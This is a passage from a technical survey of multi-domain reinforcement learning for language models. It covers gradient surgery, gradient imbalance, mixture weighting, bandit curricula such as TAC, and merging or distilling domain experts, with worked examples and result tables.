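Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), changes the gradients before adding them. If g_A · g_B is negative, it replaces g_A with

```
g_A' = g_A − ( (g_A · g_B) / |g_B|² ) · g_B
```

In the example, g_A · g_B is −0.5 and |g_B|² is 1.25, so

```
g_A' = (1, 0) + 0.4 · (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)
```

The new gradient is at right angles to g_B, so a small step along it no longer lowers the reward on B. Applying the same operation to g_B, using the original g_A, gives (0, 1). The sum is (0.8, 1.4), which raises the reward on A at a rate of 0.8 and on B at a rate of 1.0. Both rates are higher than the 0.5 and 0.75 from plain addition.

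Part of this improvement comes from taking a longer step, since the new sum has length 1.61 and the old one 1.12. If both steps had the same length, PCGrad would give A about 11% more than plain addition and B about 8% less. The reason is that (0.8, 1.4) equals 1.5·g_A + 1.4·g_B. With two conflicting domains, PCGrad amounts to raising both weights, and it multiplies A's by

```
1 + |cosine| · |g_B| / |g_A|
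```

PCGrad therefore increases the weight of the shorter gradient more, which partly corrects an imbalance in size. But it doesn't change gradients that don't conflict, and it barely changes those that conflict only slightly. If the cosine is −0.001 and one gradient is five times as long as the other, PCGrad raises the weight of the shorter one by 0.5%.

With more than two domains, PCGrad compares each domain's gradient with the others one at a time, in random order, and projects it whenever the two conflict.

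Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the optimum of the combined loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. At such a point both projected gradients are zero, so training stops even if one gradient is longer and adding the two would still reduce the combined loss. They consider this unlikely in practice because sampling noise keeps the gradients from being exactly opposite.

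Their other result gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the combined loss no higher than an ordinary step would. The curvature and the step size must be large enough, and the cosine must satisfy

```
cosine ≤ −2·|g_A|·|g_B| / (|g_A|² + |g_B|²)
```

In the example, the cosine would have to be −0.99 or lower, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Even when one gradient is 5.7 times as long as the other, the cosine has to be −0.34 or lower. The condition on step size is also demanding, because on a quadratic loss it requires a step so long that ordinary gradient descent would overshoot and fail to lower the loss. PCGrad may also help when these conditions aren't met, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

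Yu and colleagues tested the method on image tasks and on reinforcement learning problems outside language modeling, and reported an improvement of more than 30 points in multi-task reinforcement learning.

### Surgery on each module separately

The inner product of two domains' gradients over a whole network is the sum of their inner products in each module, such as an attention or feed-forward block. If a network has two modules with inner products of −0.5 and +0.8, the total is +0.3, and PCGrad applied to the whole network makes no change. If the second value is +0.3 instead, the total is −0.2, and PCGrad alters the gradients in both modules, including the one where they agreed.

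*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (February 2026) therefore applies the projection to each module independently. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on equal shares of math and general chat. They found that the two domains' gradients often conflicted and that the conflicts varied from module to module.

The table compares plain mixing, PCGrad on the whole network, and PCGrad on each module. The average covers eleven tests: three each for math, chat and general ability, and two for instruction following.

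| Model and method | Math | Chat | Instruction following | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Llama, whole network | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.1 |
| Llama, each module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, whole network | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen, each module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 44.9 |

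Modular surgery raised the average by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Ordinary PCGrad came within 0.1 points of that on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, so the evidence that working module by module helps is weak.

The gains are mostly in chat. Math rose by 1.1 points on Qwen and fell by 0.6 on Llama. On Qwen, the score on a single chat test, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 26.2 to 59.3, which accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement. Without that test, the average gain would be 1.7 points.

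With instruction-following data added as a third training domain, modular surgery raised Llama's average from 27.3 to 32.6 but Qwen's only from 44.6 to 45.0. On Qwen, plain mixing now scored 49.3 on chat, up from 38.0 with two domains and slightly above the 48.2 for modular surgery. The extra data may have helped chat, or the two-domain run may have turned out unusually badly. Either way, the benefit of modular surgery on Qwen depended heavily on the training mixture.

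General chat also has no exact verifier. A reward model scored the chat responses, so the experiments mix two kinds of reward as well as two kinds of task. In these experiments, math training usually made the model's output less random, and chat training made it more random. Domains with opposite effects like these are likely to have conflicting gradients, but other pairs, such as math and science, may not.

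The gradient surgery took only about 163 seconds in a run of about 30 hours, but the system has to store a separate gradient for each domain.

### Gradients of very different sizes

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured gradient sizes during mixed GRPO training of the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. One mixture combined contest programming, the CountDown number game, MATH (a collection of competition problems) and FinQA (questions about financial tables and text). The other combined three math tasks: DeepScaleR, MATH and basic arithmetic. They sampled the tasks with equal probability so that differences in dataset size did not affect the comparison.

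The size of a gradient is harder to measure than it seems, because each batch gives only a noisy estimate. Squaring the estimate's length counts the noise as well:

```
average of |estimate|² = |true gradient|² + noise variance / batch size
```

Here the noise variance is summed over all parameters, so in a large model it can be much larger than the quantity being estimated. Wu and colleagues split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, its contribution to the inner product averages to zero. To save computation, they used only the gradients of the last attention block. In a check on Qwen2.5-3B, the first and middle blocks showed the same pattern, with more noise.

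On Qwen2.5-7B, the code gradient was up to 3.9 times as long as the MATH gradient (15 times in squared length). In the math-only mixture, the arithmetic gradient was up to 5.7 times as long as those of the other tasks (33 times in squared length). Because all the tasks shared one learning rate, arithmetic trained as if its rate were up to 5.7 times that of the others. Lowering the rate to suit arithmetic slows down the other tasks.

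Wu and colleagues describe this as a bias toward the tasks with large gradients. But the averaged gradient is still the gradient of the equally weighted objective. Imbalance therefore affects how fast each domain improves, and so how much it has improved when training stops, but doesn't by itself change which model would be best.

### Large gradients without large gains

The imbalance may not be useful, because the domains with the largest gradients did not always have the most left to learn. Wu and colleagues estimated this using the learning gain at a given step, which is the average reward over the next several steps minus the average over the previous several. In the four-domain run, code had the largest gradient but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic kept its large gradient in the second half of training, when it was improving less than any other task.

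They explain the mismatch with two standard conditions from optimization theory, which give

```
2μ ≤ |gradient|² / (current loss − lowest possible loss) ≤ 2β
```

where μ and β depend on how sharply the task's loss curves. Within one task, the squared gradient should therefore shrink roughly in step with the remaining room for improvement. Between tasks, the ratio can differ a great deal. Take the losses 50x² and 0.5x². At x = 0.1 for the first and x = 1 for the second, both are 0.5 above their minimum, but the squared gradients are 100 and 1. Real training losses need not satisfy these conditions, so this shows how a mismatch can arise rather than why it arose here.

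Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks according to gradient size, with each task having at least a 10% chance of being sampled. If the tasks with the largest gradients were also the most promising, this should have raised the average test score.

| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient | Three math tasks, equal sampling | Three math tasks, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
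| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.37 | 50.46 | 63.33 | 64.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.62 | 46.12 | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.97 | 60.48 | 69.67 | 66.00 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. It fell most for the 7B model on math, where the extra arithmetic training raised the arithmetic score from 99.2% to 99.6% while the DeepScaleR score fell from 41.4% to 34.2%.

Most of the other differences are too small to trust, because runs with nearly identical sampling can evidently differ by about 3 points. Wu and colleagues repeated the four-domain runs, varying how strongly gradient size influenced sampling. At the weakest setting, the proportions were nearly equal, yet Llama's average was 43.69, about 3 points below the run with exactly equal sampling. Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient size is a poor guide to which domain will improve, not that sampling by gradient size is always worse.

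The experiment also doesn't show that the natural imbalance hurts performance. It made the imbalance stronger, whereas a direct test would make the gradients equal in size and see whether scores rise. The closest evidence comes from *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, where rescaling the advantages separately for each task raised the average on Qwen from 40.4 to 41.9, a smaller gain than from PCGrad. But gradients can still differ in size after this rescaling evens out the advantages.

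### What doesn't explain the imbalance

In GRPO, the advantage multiplies each answer's contribution to the gradient. Wu and colleagues found that larger advantages go with larger gradients within a task, but that this relationship doesn't hold between tasks. When the average size of the advantages was the same, FinQA's gradient was much larger than MATH's.

Accuracy doesn't explain the differences either. As a task's reward rose during training, its gradient tended to shrink, but tasks with higher rewards did not consistently have smaller gradients than tasks with lower ones. Prompt length also doesn't explain them. FinQA has long prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients, but arithmetic has the shortest prompts, averaging 105, and the largest gradients in its mixture.

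Wu and colleagues conclude that the imbalance comes from inherent differences between the tasks, but they don't identify those differences. One possible difference is how similar the problems within a task are. Arithmetic problems resemble one another, so their gradients may point the same way and add up, while the gradients from varied competition problems may partly cancel. Comparing the gradients of individual prompts within each task would test this.

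### Why reinforcement learning might keep domains apart

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that domains interfere much less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written solutions. They start from the fact that the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero.

Let S_k be the gradient of the log-probability of answer k, meaning the direction that makes that answer more probable. Leaving out clipping and any penalty for drift, the GRPO gradient for one prompt with G answers is

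```
g = (1/G) · Σ_k A_k · S_k
```

Now split each S_k into the group's average, S̄, and a remainder, δ_k:

```
g = (1/G) · S̄ · Σ_k A_k + (1/G) · Σ_k A_k · δ_k
  = (1/G) · Σ_k A_k · δ_k
```

The first term vanishes, so the update excludes anything that all the answers in the group have in common. Supervised fine-tuning gives every solution the same positive weight, so the common direction remains in its update.

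When rewards are 1 or 0, the result has a simpler form. If a share p of the answers is correct, then

```
g = √(p(1−p)) · (average S of correct answers − average S of wrong answers)
```

The update depends only on what distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues use the cancellation to bound the interference between domains. They assume that the remainders have an average squared length of at most V_A² in domain A and V_B² in domain B, so the expected inner product of the two domains' gradients can't exceed V_A · V_B. The corresponding bound for supervised fine-tuning uses the full length of the S vectors instead of the remainders. They measured a full length of about 7 in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the full length was about 0.1 and the length of the remainders was about 0.01.

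### Small gradients can still conflict

The bound shows that the inner product is small, but it doesn't show that the gradients are at right angles, because two short gradients pointing in opposite directions also satisfy it.

To argue that the remainders from different domains are nearly orthogonal, Zhu and colleagues also assume that they are independent random vectors with mean zero. In a space with billions of dimensions, such vectors are almost always close to orthogonal. But the advantage-weighted remainders can't average to zero across a domain's prompts and answers, because then the expected gradient would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Each domain's expected gradient therefore has a definite direction, and sampling the domains independently doesn't determine the angle between those directions.

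The gradients of two domains can still oppose each other after the cancellation. Suppose correct answers tend to be longer than wrong ones in math and shorter in logic. The length that all answers share would cancel, but the two domains would still push length in opposite directions. This is a realistic possibility, because in Cheng and colleagues' single-domain runs, answers grew longer in math and shorter in logic.

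In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues treat the angle more explicitly. They assume that every S vector consists of one direction common to both domains plus a much shorter remainder. If the remainders of different domains have cosines no larger than γ in size, and those within a domain no larger than γ_in, then

```
|cosine of the two domains' gradients| ≤ γ·G / (1 − γ_in·G)
```

If each prompt has 16 answers and γ_in is negligible, a γ of 0.001 limits the cosine to 0.016, but a γ above 1/16 gives no useful limit. The conclusion therefore depends on γ being small. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that γ may not be small and that some pairs of domains will interfere.

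They also measured the cosine similarity between the S vectors of different domains, using 200 examples per task. It was around 0.001 in reinforcement learning and 0.1 in supervised fine-tuning. These values support the claim of low overlap, but they don't fit the proposed explanation well. The S vectors still contain the common direction that the advantages later remove, so if that direction were strong and shared across domains, the cosines should have been close to 1. The low cosines suggest that this direction is mostly specific to each prompt or domain.

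### Transfer in Zhu and colleagues' experiments

Zhu and colleagues began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They used reinforcement learning to train it separately on math, science, logic and code, training small added matrices instead of all the parameters. The table shows the change from the starting model in percentage points.

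| Trained on | Math | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +3.6 | +7.6 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Science | +1.2 | +13.6 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Logic | +1.8 | +6.1 | +7.0 | +1.1 |
| Code | −0.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 | +2.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on domains outside the training data by 2.3 points on average, and the only decrease was 0.4 points. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on other domains by 5.1 points on average. Many of the individual changes are within the reported margins of error, but the difference between the two methods is large. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cancellation, though, because the two methods also used different training data and learning rates.

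How much mixed training lowered scores depended on the model's size and the training method. When the researchers trained all the parameters with GRPO, the mixed 1.5B model averaged 0.3 points lower over six tests than the four single-domain models did in their own domains, and the mixed 7B model averaged 0.9 points lower. The gap for the 1.5B model grew to 1.8 points when they trained only the small added matrices, and to 2.4 points when they trained all the parameters with Proximal Policy Optimization.

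They did find interference from one domain, logic games such as Sudoku and mazes. They trained one model on the games and another on math, then combined the two models' weight changes without further training. The combined model did 4.0% worse on math than the math model and 6.0% worse on games than the games model. Code and games also conflicted. So the low interference between math, science, logic and code doesn't extend to every task with a verifier.

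### Whether small conflicts can cause the observed losses

The studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Wu and colleagues measured the sizes of gradients, while Zhu and colleagues were mainly concerned with their directions. Two gradients can be nearly orthogonal and also differ greatly in length. Zhu and colleagues mention gradient imbalance as a possible reason why mixed training gained less than sequential training in some of their runs.

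*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* reports frequent conflicts, but it mixed math with chat, while Zhu and colleagues used only domains with verifiers and a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. On Qwen, mixing lowered the chat score to 38.0, from 47.9 for a model trained on chat alone, and the math score to 58.9 from 61.3. Zhu and colleagues' mixtures lost between 0.3 and 2.4 points on average, so only the chat loss is clearly larger. Conflict is a plausible cause of that loss, but the two studies also differ in their domains, type of reward and starting models.

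If the gradients of two equally weighted domains have a cosine of −0.001, a small step harms one domain only when the other's gradient is more than 1,000 times as long. The largest ratio Wu and colleagues report is 5.7, and at that ratio the cosine has to be below −0.17 for a small step to cause harm. If the true cosines in a mixed run are as small as those Zhu and colleagues report, direct conflict between gradients can't explain a lasting loss of performance.

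However, the true cosines may be larger in magnitude than the measured ones, because noise that inflates the length of a gradient estimate also shrinks its cosine with any other gradient. If noise makes up 99% of the squared length of both estimates, a true cosine of −0.2 will appear as about −0.002. Wu and colleagues corrected for this noise when measuring gradient size, but Zhu and colleagues describe no similar correction for their cosines. Adaptive optimizers also rescale the step for each parameter, so the update they apply can conflict with a domain even if the raw gradients barely do.

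A domain can also suffer without any conflict, through the kind of curvature that Ding and colleagues blamed for the loss of math ability after question-answering training. Even if B's gradient is exactly at right angles to A's, B's part of the step changes A's loss by

```
½ · η² · g_Bᵀ H g_B
```

where H is the curvature of A's loss and η includes B's mixture weight. If the curvature in that direction is positive, the change is harmful, and it grows with the square of B's gradient. A gradient with 33 times the squared length does 33 times as much of this damage for the same direction and learning rate.

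This would make imbalance harmful even in mixtures where PCGrad changes almost nothing. Making the gradients equal in size should then help more than projecting them, but projection should help more if conflict is the main cause. Testing each correction on the same verifier-only mixture, over several seeds, would show whether imbalance or conflict matters more.

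## Choosing how much of each domain to train on, and when

Gradient surgery changes how the domains' updates combine after the trainer has drawn a batch. A developer can also choose the mixture weights beforehand. These can be based on dataset sizes, the developer's judgment, or a prediction from earlier runs, or a rule can adjust them during training.

### Dataset size and equal shares

The simplest choice is to pool all the data and sample uniformly. Each domain's weight then depends on the size of its dataset, which reflects how easy the problems were to collect, not how much training the model needs in that domain. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the Guru corpus but replaced its science questions with a collection of 1.4 million. This would have raised science from about 4% of the full pool to about 94%, so they capped every domain at 1,000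 prompts.

Equal shares avoid this problem, but the developer has to cut the large datasets or repeat the small ones. Li and colleagues cut CountDown from 490,000 problems to 10,000. With equal shares of the original Guru, a model would train on each science question 15 times for every pass through the math. Equal shares also don't account for how much the model can still improve in each domain or how much training on that domain helps the others.

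A moderate imbalance between domains may not matter much. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on two pools of 6,000 prompts. One had 1,000 prompts from each of six domains. The other had 1,500 each for math and science, 1,000 each for code and logic, and 500 each for simulation and tables. When domains were sampled in proportion to their size, the equal pool averaged 31.8 and the other 30.8. The whole difference comes from Zebra puzzles, a logic task, although both pools had the same number of logic prompts. The Zebra score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points for the equal pool.

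### Blends set by hand

In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) compared blends of math and general reasoning questions, the latter from subjects such as law, economics and the sciences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three sources of math questions and three of general reasoning questions. The table orders the blends by their share of math.

| Blend | Math share | Five general tests | Two math tests | All seven |
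|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.99 | 44.15 | 44.75 |
| General only | 0% | 49.18 | 63.60 | 53.30 |
| By dataset size | 33% | 50.52 | 68.50 | 55.66 |
| Two parts general, one part math | 34% | 52.84 | 71.30 | 58.12 |
| By each source's score | 53% | 51.63 | 70.25 | 56.95 |
| Two parts math, one part general | 66% | 51.75 | 72.65 | 57.72 |
| Math only | 100% | 51.23 | 74.30 | 57.82 |

Akter and colleagues recommend two parts general reasoning to one part math, the blend with the highest average score. But their general sources contain about twice as many questions as their math sources, so sampling by dataset size gives almost the same blend. Each source's weight differs by at most 0.4 percentage points between the two blends, yet their scores differ by 2.46 points. Such small differences in weight can hardly explain that gap, which probably reflects variation between training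 runs or some other difference in the setup.

That gap is also larger than the differences among the other four blends that include math, so the experiment can't rank them. Reversing the ratio to two parts math changed the average by only 0.4 points. Akter and colleagues report that the recommended blend beat math alone by 1.61 points, but that figure covers only the five general tests. The blend scored 3 points lower on the two math tests, so its overall lead was 0.3 points.

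Training on general questions alone did clearly worse, even on the general tests, where it scored 2 points below training on math alone. Most of that gap seems to come from the answer format, because the verifier required an exact match with both the letter and the text of the correct option. When Akter and colleagues asked for only the letter, the average on the general tests rose from 49.18 to 50.95, close to the math-only model's 51.23.

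The recommended blend had a clearer effect on answer length. On general questions, the model trained on the blend averaged 385 tokens per correct answer, compared with 639 for the math-only model. On math, the averages were 622 and 731.

For the blend weighted "by each source's score", Akter and colleagues trained a model on each source alone for 250 steps and weighted the source by that model's average test score. The weight depends on the final score rather than the improvement, so a source gets weight even if training on it lowered the score. Training questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, reduced the average from 44.75 to 34.78 and still got a weight of 13%. Since all six scores fell between 34 and 54, the weights ranged only from 13% to 20%. As Akter and colleagues point out, a single average also doesn't show what each source is good for.

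### Predicting results from the weights

Instead of keeping the best of a few blends, a developer can fit a formula to their results and calculate which untried blend should do better. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDoMoDo*, did this for Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. Their five training datasets cover object recognition, finding the object that a phrase describes, geometry, spatial questions and science. For weights w_1 to w_5, the formula is

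```
predicted score = a + Σ_i b_i·w_i + Σ_i Σ_j C_ij·w_i·w_j
```

The b terms represent each dataset's individual effect, and the C terms how pairs of datasets help or hinder each other. To estimate them, Liang and colleagues trained on single datasets, on equal shares of all but one, and on equal shares of all five. They also trained with weights set by simpler rules, then fitted the formula and searched for the weights with the highest predicted score.

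With two domains, three runs are enough to fit the formula. Suppose a model scores 50 after training on domain B alone, 56 after training on domain A alone, and 60 after training on equal shares. If w is A's weight, the fitted curve is

```
predicted score = 50 + 34w − 28w²
```

The predicted score peaks at 60.3 when w = 0.61, only 0.3 points above equal shares. Moving w by 0.1 from the peak lowers the predicted score by only about 0.3 points, so a developer doesn't need the exact optimum. It would also be hard to confirm, because repeated runs of the same recipe can differ by more than 0.3 points.

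The method needs many more training runs as domains are added. Because the weights must sum to 1, the formula has 15 independent coefficients for five domains and 55 for ten, and fitting it takes at least one complete training run per coefficient. With five datasets, training on each one alone, leaving out each one in turn, and using all of them gives only 11 mixtures, too few to fit the 15 coefficients.

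Liang and colleagues report that their best mixture improved accuracy on benchmarks outside the training datasets by an average of 5.24% over equal shares. They fitted the formula to scores on the same benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The weights also affected the amount of training, because a run stopped when any dataset ran out. The smallest dataset had 1,326 examples and the largest had 15,000, so a low score for a mixture weighted heavily toward the smallest may partly reflect a short run. Text-only domains such as math, code and logic could also interact differently.

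### Choosing domains with a bandit

Unlike fixed weights, an adaptive rule can change how much the model trains on a domain when it stops improving there. Several researchers have treated the choice of weights as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler playing slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

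In training, each domain is a machine. At every step, the trainer picks a domain, makes one GRPO update on a batch from that domain, and calculates a feedback score S for how useful the step was. It then updates Q, its running estimate of the domain's value:

```
new Q = (1 − α)·Q + α·S
```

Yang, Liu and colleagues set α to 0.3, so recent feedback counts most. This matters because a domain's value changes as the model learns. The trainer picks the next domain with probability proportional to

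```
exp( (Q + c/√(n+1)) / τ )
```

where n is the number of times it has picked that domain. The term with c is a bonus that favors rarely chosen domains, and τ controls how strongly the trainer favors high values of Q. With their setting of τ = 0.85, and ignoring the bonus, a domain whose Q is higher by 1 is about 3.2 times as likely to be chosen.

The rule's behavior depends mainly on the feedback score. Two methods from 2025, Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC) and DUMP, base it on the size of the advantages, as Yang, Liu and colleagues describe them. They call this signal learnability and measure it as the average absolute advantage in the batch. If a share p of a group's answers is correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the group's average absolute advantage is

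```
2·√(p(1−p))
```

This is 0 when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, 0.87 when a quarter are right, and 1 when half are. The rule therefore favors domains where the model succeeds about half the time.

But a large average advantage doesn't guarantee that the model is learning. A model that guesses on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time. If it gives four answers to each question, its expected average absolute advantage is 0.62, not far below the maximum of 0.81 for groups of four. Learnability also doesn't measure effects on other domains, so using it can favor a domain whose training doesn't help the others.

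### Adding an estimate of transfer

The Transfer-Aware Curriculum (TAC), which Yang, Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, keeps the bandit but adds an estimate of how much training on one domain helps the rest. After each update, it takes the gradient from the last four layers of the network, compresses it to 4,096 numbers with a fixed random projection, and scales the result to length 1. For each domain m, it keeps a running average h_m of these directions. Every two steps it calculates

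```
ρ_m = average, over the other domains j, of the cosine between h_m and h_j
```

A high ρ means little gradient conflict. TAC smooths ρ over time and rescales it:

```
T_m = (ρ_m − lowest ρ) / (highest ρ − lowest ρ),  limited to between 0 and 1
```

The transferability score T is near 1 for the domain that agrees best with the others and 0 for the one that agrees least. The denominator is also smoothed and can't fall below 0.01.

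TAC also standardizes learnability. It subtracts the running mean of the average absolute advantage and divides by the running standard deviation to get L_m. The feedback score combines the two signals:

```
S_m = β·L_m + (1 − β)·T_m
```

With β = 1 the rule uses only learnability, and with β = 0 only transferability. Yang, Liu and colleagues chose 0.2. Learnability still has a considerable effect at this setting, because L can differ between domains by more than 1. A domain two standard deviations more learnable than another gains 0.4 from the learnability term, while transferability can contribute a difference of at most 0.8.

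Because each gradient has length 1, a domain can't score highly just by having large gradients, which Wu and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what a model will learn. But the scores also omit differences in gradient size, which could make one domain's updates harmful to another. The rescaling can also amplify noise. Most of the measured cosines were within 0.15 of zero, and a gap of only 0.01 between the highest and lowest ρ can be enough to spread T across its full range, so the trainer will act on that gap even if noise caused it.

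### One selection step

Suppose a trainer is choosing among science, tables and math. The cosines are +0.12 between science and tables, +0.02 between tables and math, and −0.08 between science and math. The average absolute advantage has a running mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. For simplicity, each Q equals the current S, the trainer has picked every domain equally often, and the smoothed values match the current ones.

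| | Science | Tables | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute advantage | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Learnability, L | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average cosine, ρ | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Transferability, T | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| S from learnability only (β = 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of selection | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| S with transferability (β = 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Chance of selection | 35% | 50% | 15% |

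Based on learnability alone, the trainer would most likely choose science. Adding transferability makes tables the most likely choice, because its gradient agrees with the gradients of the other two domains. Math also becomes slightly more likely, even though it ranks last on both measures, because the gaps between the scores are smaller.

If the trainer picks tables and the new batch has an L of 0, the feedback is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The estimate for tables then falls from 0.9 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. Whenever TAC recalculates the cosines, it also updates the estimates for the domains it didn't pick, using their new T and their last measured L.

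### Adaptive rules against equal shares

Yang, Liu and colleagues compared TAC with three other rules, using the same data and compute. Each run took about 190 steps, enough for two passes over 1,000 prompts from each of six domains. The "learnability only" rule is their version of SEC, implemented by setting β = 1 in TAC. "Math first" trains on math and then on the other domains. Scores are averaged over six domains, measured with 14 tests, and over three training runs.

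| Model | Before training | Equal shares | Math first | Learnability only | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.8 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.2 | 29.2 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

TAC beat equal shares by 2.1 points on both models. Its scores had standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 points across runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The learnability-only rule scored 0.3 points higher than equal shares on Qwen and 0.7 lower on Llama, where its standard deviation was 1.5, so an adaptive rule does not necessarily beat equal shares. TAC's extra calculations added less than 1% to training time.

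In single runs on other Qwen3 models, TAC beat equal shares by 3.5 points on the 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 2.2 points on the 4-billion-parameter model. With the unequal pool of 6,000 prompts, it scored 32.7, versus 30.8 for sampling by dataset size.

The gains were uneven across domains. On Qwen3-1.7B, logic accounted for about 40% of the improvement, almost all of it from Zebra puzzles, where the score rose from 24.9% to 34.7%. On Llama, tables and math improved most, and the simulation average fell by about a point.

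The two bandits chose different mixtures. By about step 60, the learnability-only rule was drawing half its batches from science, which remained its main domain. TAC also favored science for a while but then moved to tables. In separate single-domain runs, training on tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for math. The science questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses may have helped make them look learnable, but the researchers did not test this.

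Math and code had the lowest transferability, and their gradients had negative cosine similarity with those of most other domains. TAC sampled math least, yet it scored 60.1% on MATH500 with Qwen and 46.9% with Llama, compared with 59.6% and 41.9% when all domains were sampled equally. This fits the single-domain experiments, where math improved after training on almost any domain.

The experiment doesn't show that the weights need to change during training. TAC's advantage may come simply from using more table problems, and a run with weights fixed at TAC's averages would test this. Under every rule, each batch also came from a single domain, so TAC's lead could be different against ordinary mixed training, where each update combines several domains.

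The gain may also be slightly inflated, because TAC's main settings were the best or joint best in sweeps scored on the same benchmarks. In one of these sweeps, switching to another standard type of random projection lowered the average by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Both types should preserve the angles between gradients about equally well, so differences of that size may be mostly noise.

### Ordering and filtering by difficulty

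Developers can also choose which problems to train on within each domain. Akter and colleagues removed questions that Qwen2.5-7B could already answer and trained the 32B model on the rest. The model averaged 67.99 with the filter and 65.84 without it. That gain is about as large as the unexplained gap between their two nearly identical blends, so confirming it would also require repeated runs.

Li and colleagues tried ordering problems by difficulty within a single domain. They sorted Knights-and-Knaves puzzles into six levels, from three to eight sub-questions per puzzle, and trained the base model for 175 steps on each level, starting with the easiest. Accuracy reached 97.29%, versus 94.29% with the levels mixed. The six stages total 1,050 steps, about as many as the 25 passes planned for the mixed run would take, so longer training is unlikely to explain the gain.

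In another run, Li and colleagues made two changes at the start of each stage, which they call a policy refresh. They replaced the reference model, the copy used to penalize drift, with the current model, so the model was no longer penalized for what it had learned in earlier stages. They also cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients, which removed momentum from easier puzzles. Accuracy rose to 99.71%, but they made both changes together, so we can't tell which one helped.

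The scores are consistent with a test of 700 puzzles and 40 errors with mixed difficulty, 19 with ordering by difficulty, and 2 with the policy refresh. They don't show how ordering would affect math or code.

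## Training separate experts and combining them

Domains compete for prompts and updates only when they share a training run. A developer can avoid this by training a separate copy of the starting model on each domain and then combining these experts. Each domain can have its own settings, as in sequential training, and different teams can work on the experts at the same time. But the experts' abilities still have to fit into one set of parameters, so interference can return when the developer combines them.

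Developers mainly combine experts in two ways. Merging adds up the experts' parameter changes without further training. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) trains a student model to imitate each expert in that expert's domain.

### Merging the experts' weights

Let θ_0 be the parameters of the starting model and θ_i those of the expert for domain i. The expert's task vector, τ_i = θ_i − θ_0, is the total change that training made. The simplest merging rule, called task arithmetic, adds the N task vectors and scales the sum:

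```
θ_merged = θ_0 + λ · (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_N)
```

Setting λ to 1/N gives the average of the experts.

Suppose three experts changed one parameter by +0.10, +0.02 and −0.06. Averaging changes it by +0.02, and task arithmetic with λ = 0.6 changes it by +0.036. In both, the negative change partly cancels the positive ones. To prevent this, a rule called TIES discards each expert's smallest changes, finds which sign has the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. If +0.02 is small enough to discard, TIES also drops −0.06, because the positive total is larger, and changes the parameter by +0.10.

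Merging takes minutes and needs no prompts or verifiers, but the experts must share an architecture and starting model. Otherwise, their task vectors would not be changes to the same parameters.

### Distilling the experts into one student

In MOPD, the student answers prompts from every domain, and the expert for each prompt's domain acts as its teacher. The loss is

```
L(θ) = average, over prompts and student answers, of Σ_t KL( π_θ(·|s_t) ‖ π_i(·|s_t) )
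```

Here s_t is the prompt plus the answer up to token t, and π_θ and π_i are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree.

The exact calculation compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student actually wrote, o_t, and gives it the advantage

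```
A_t = log π_i(o_t|s_t) − log π_θ(o_t|s_t)
```

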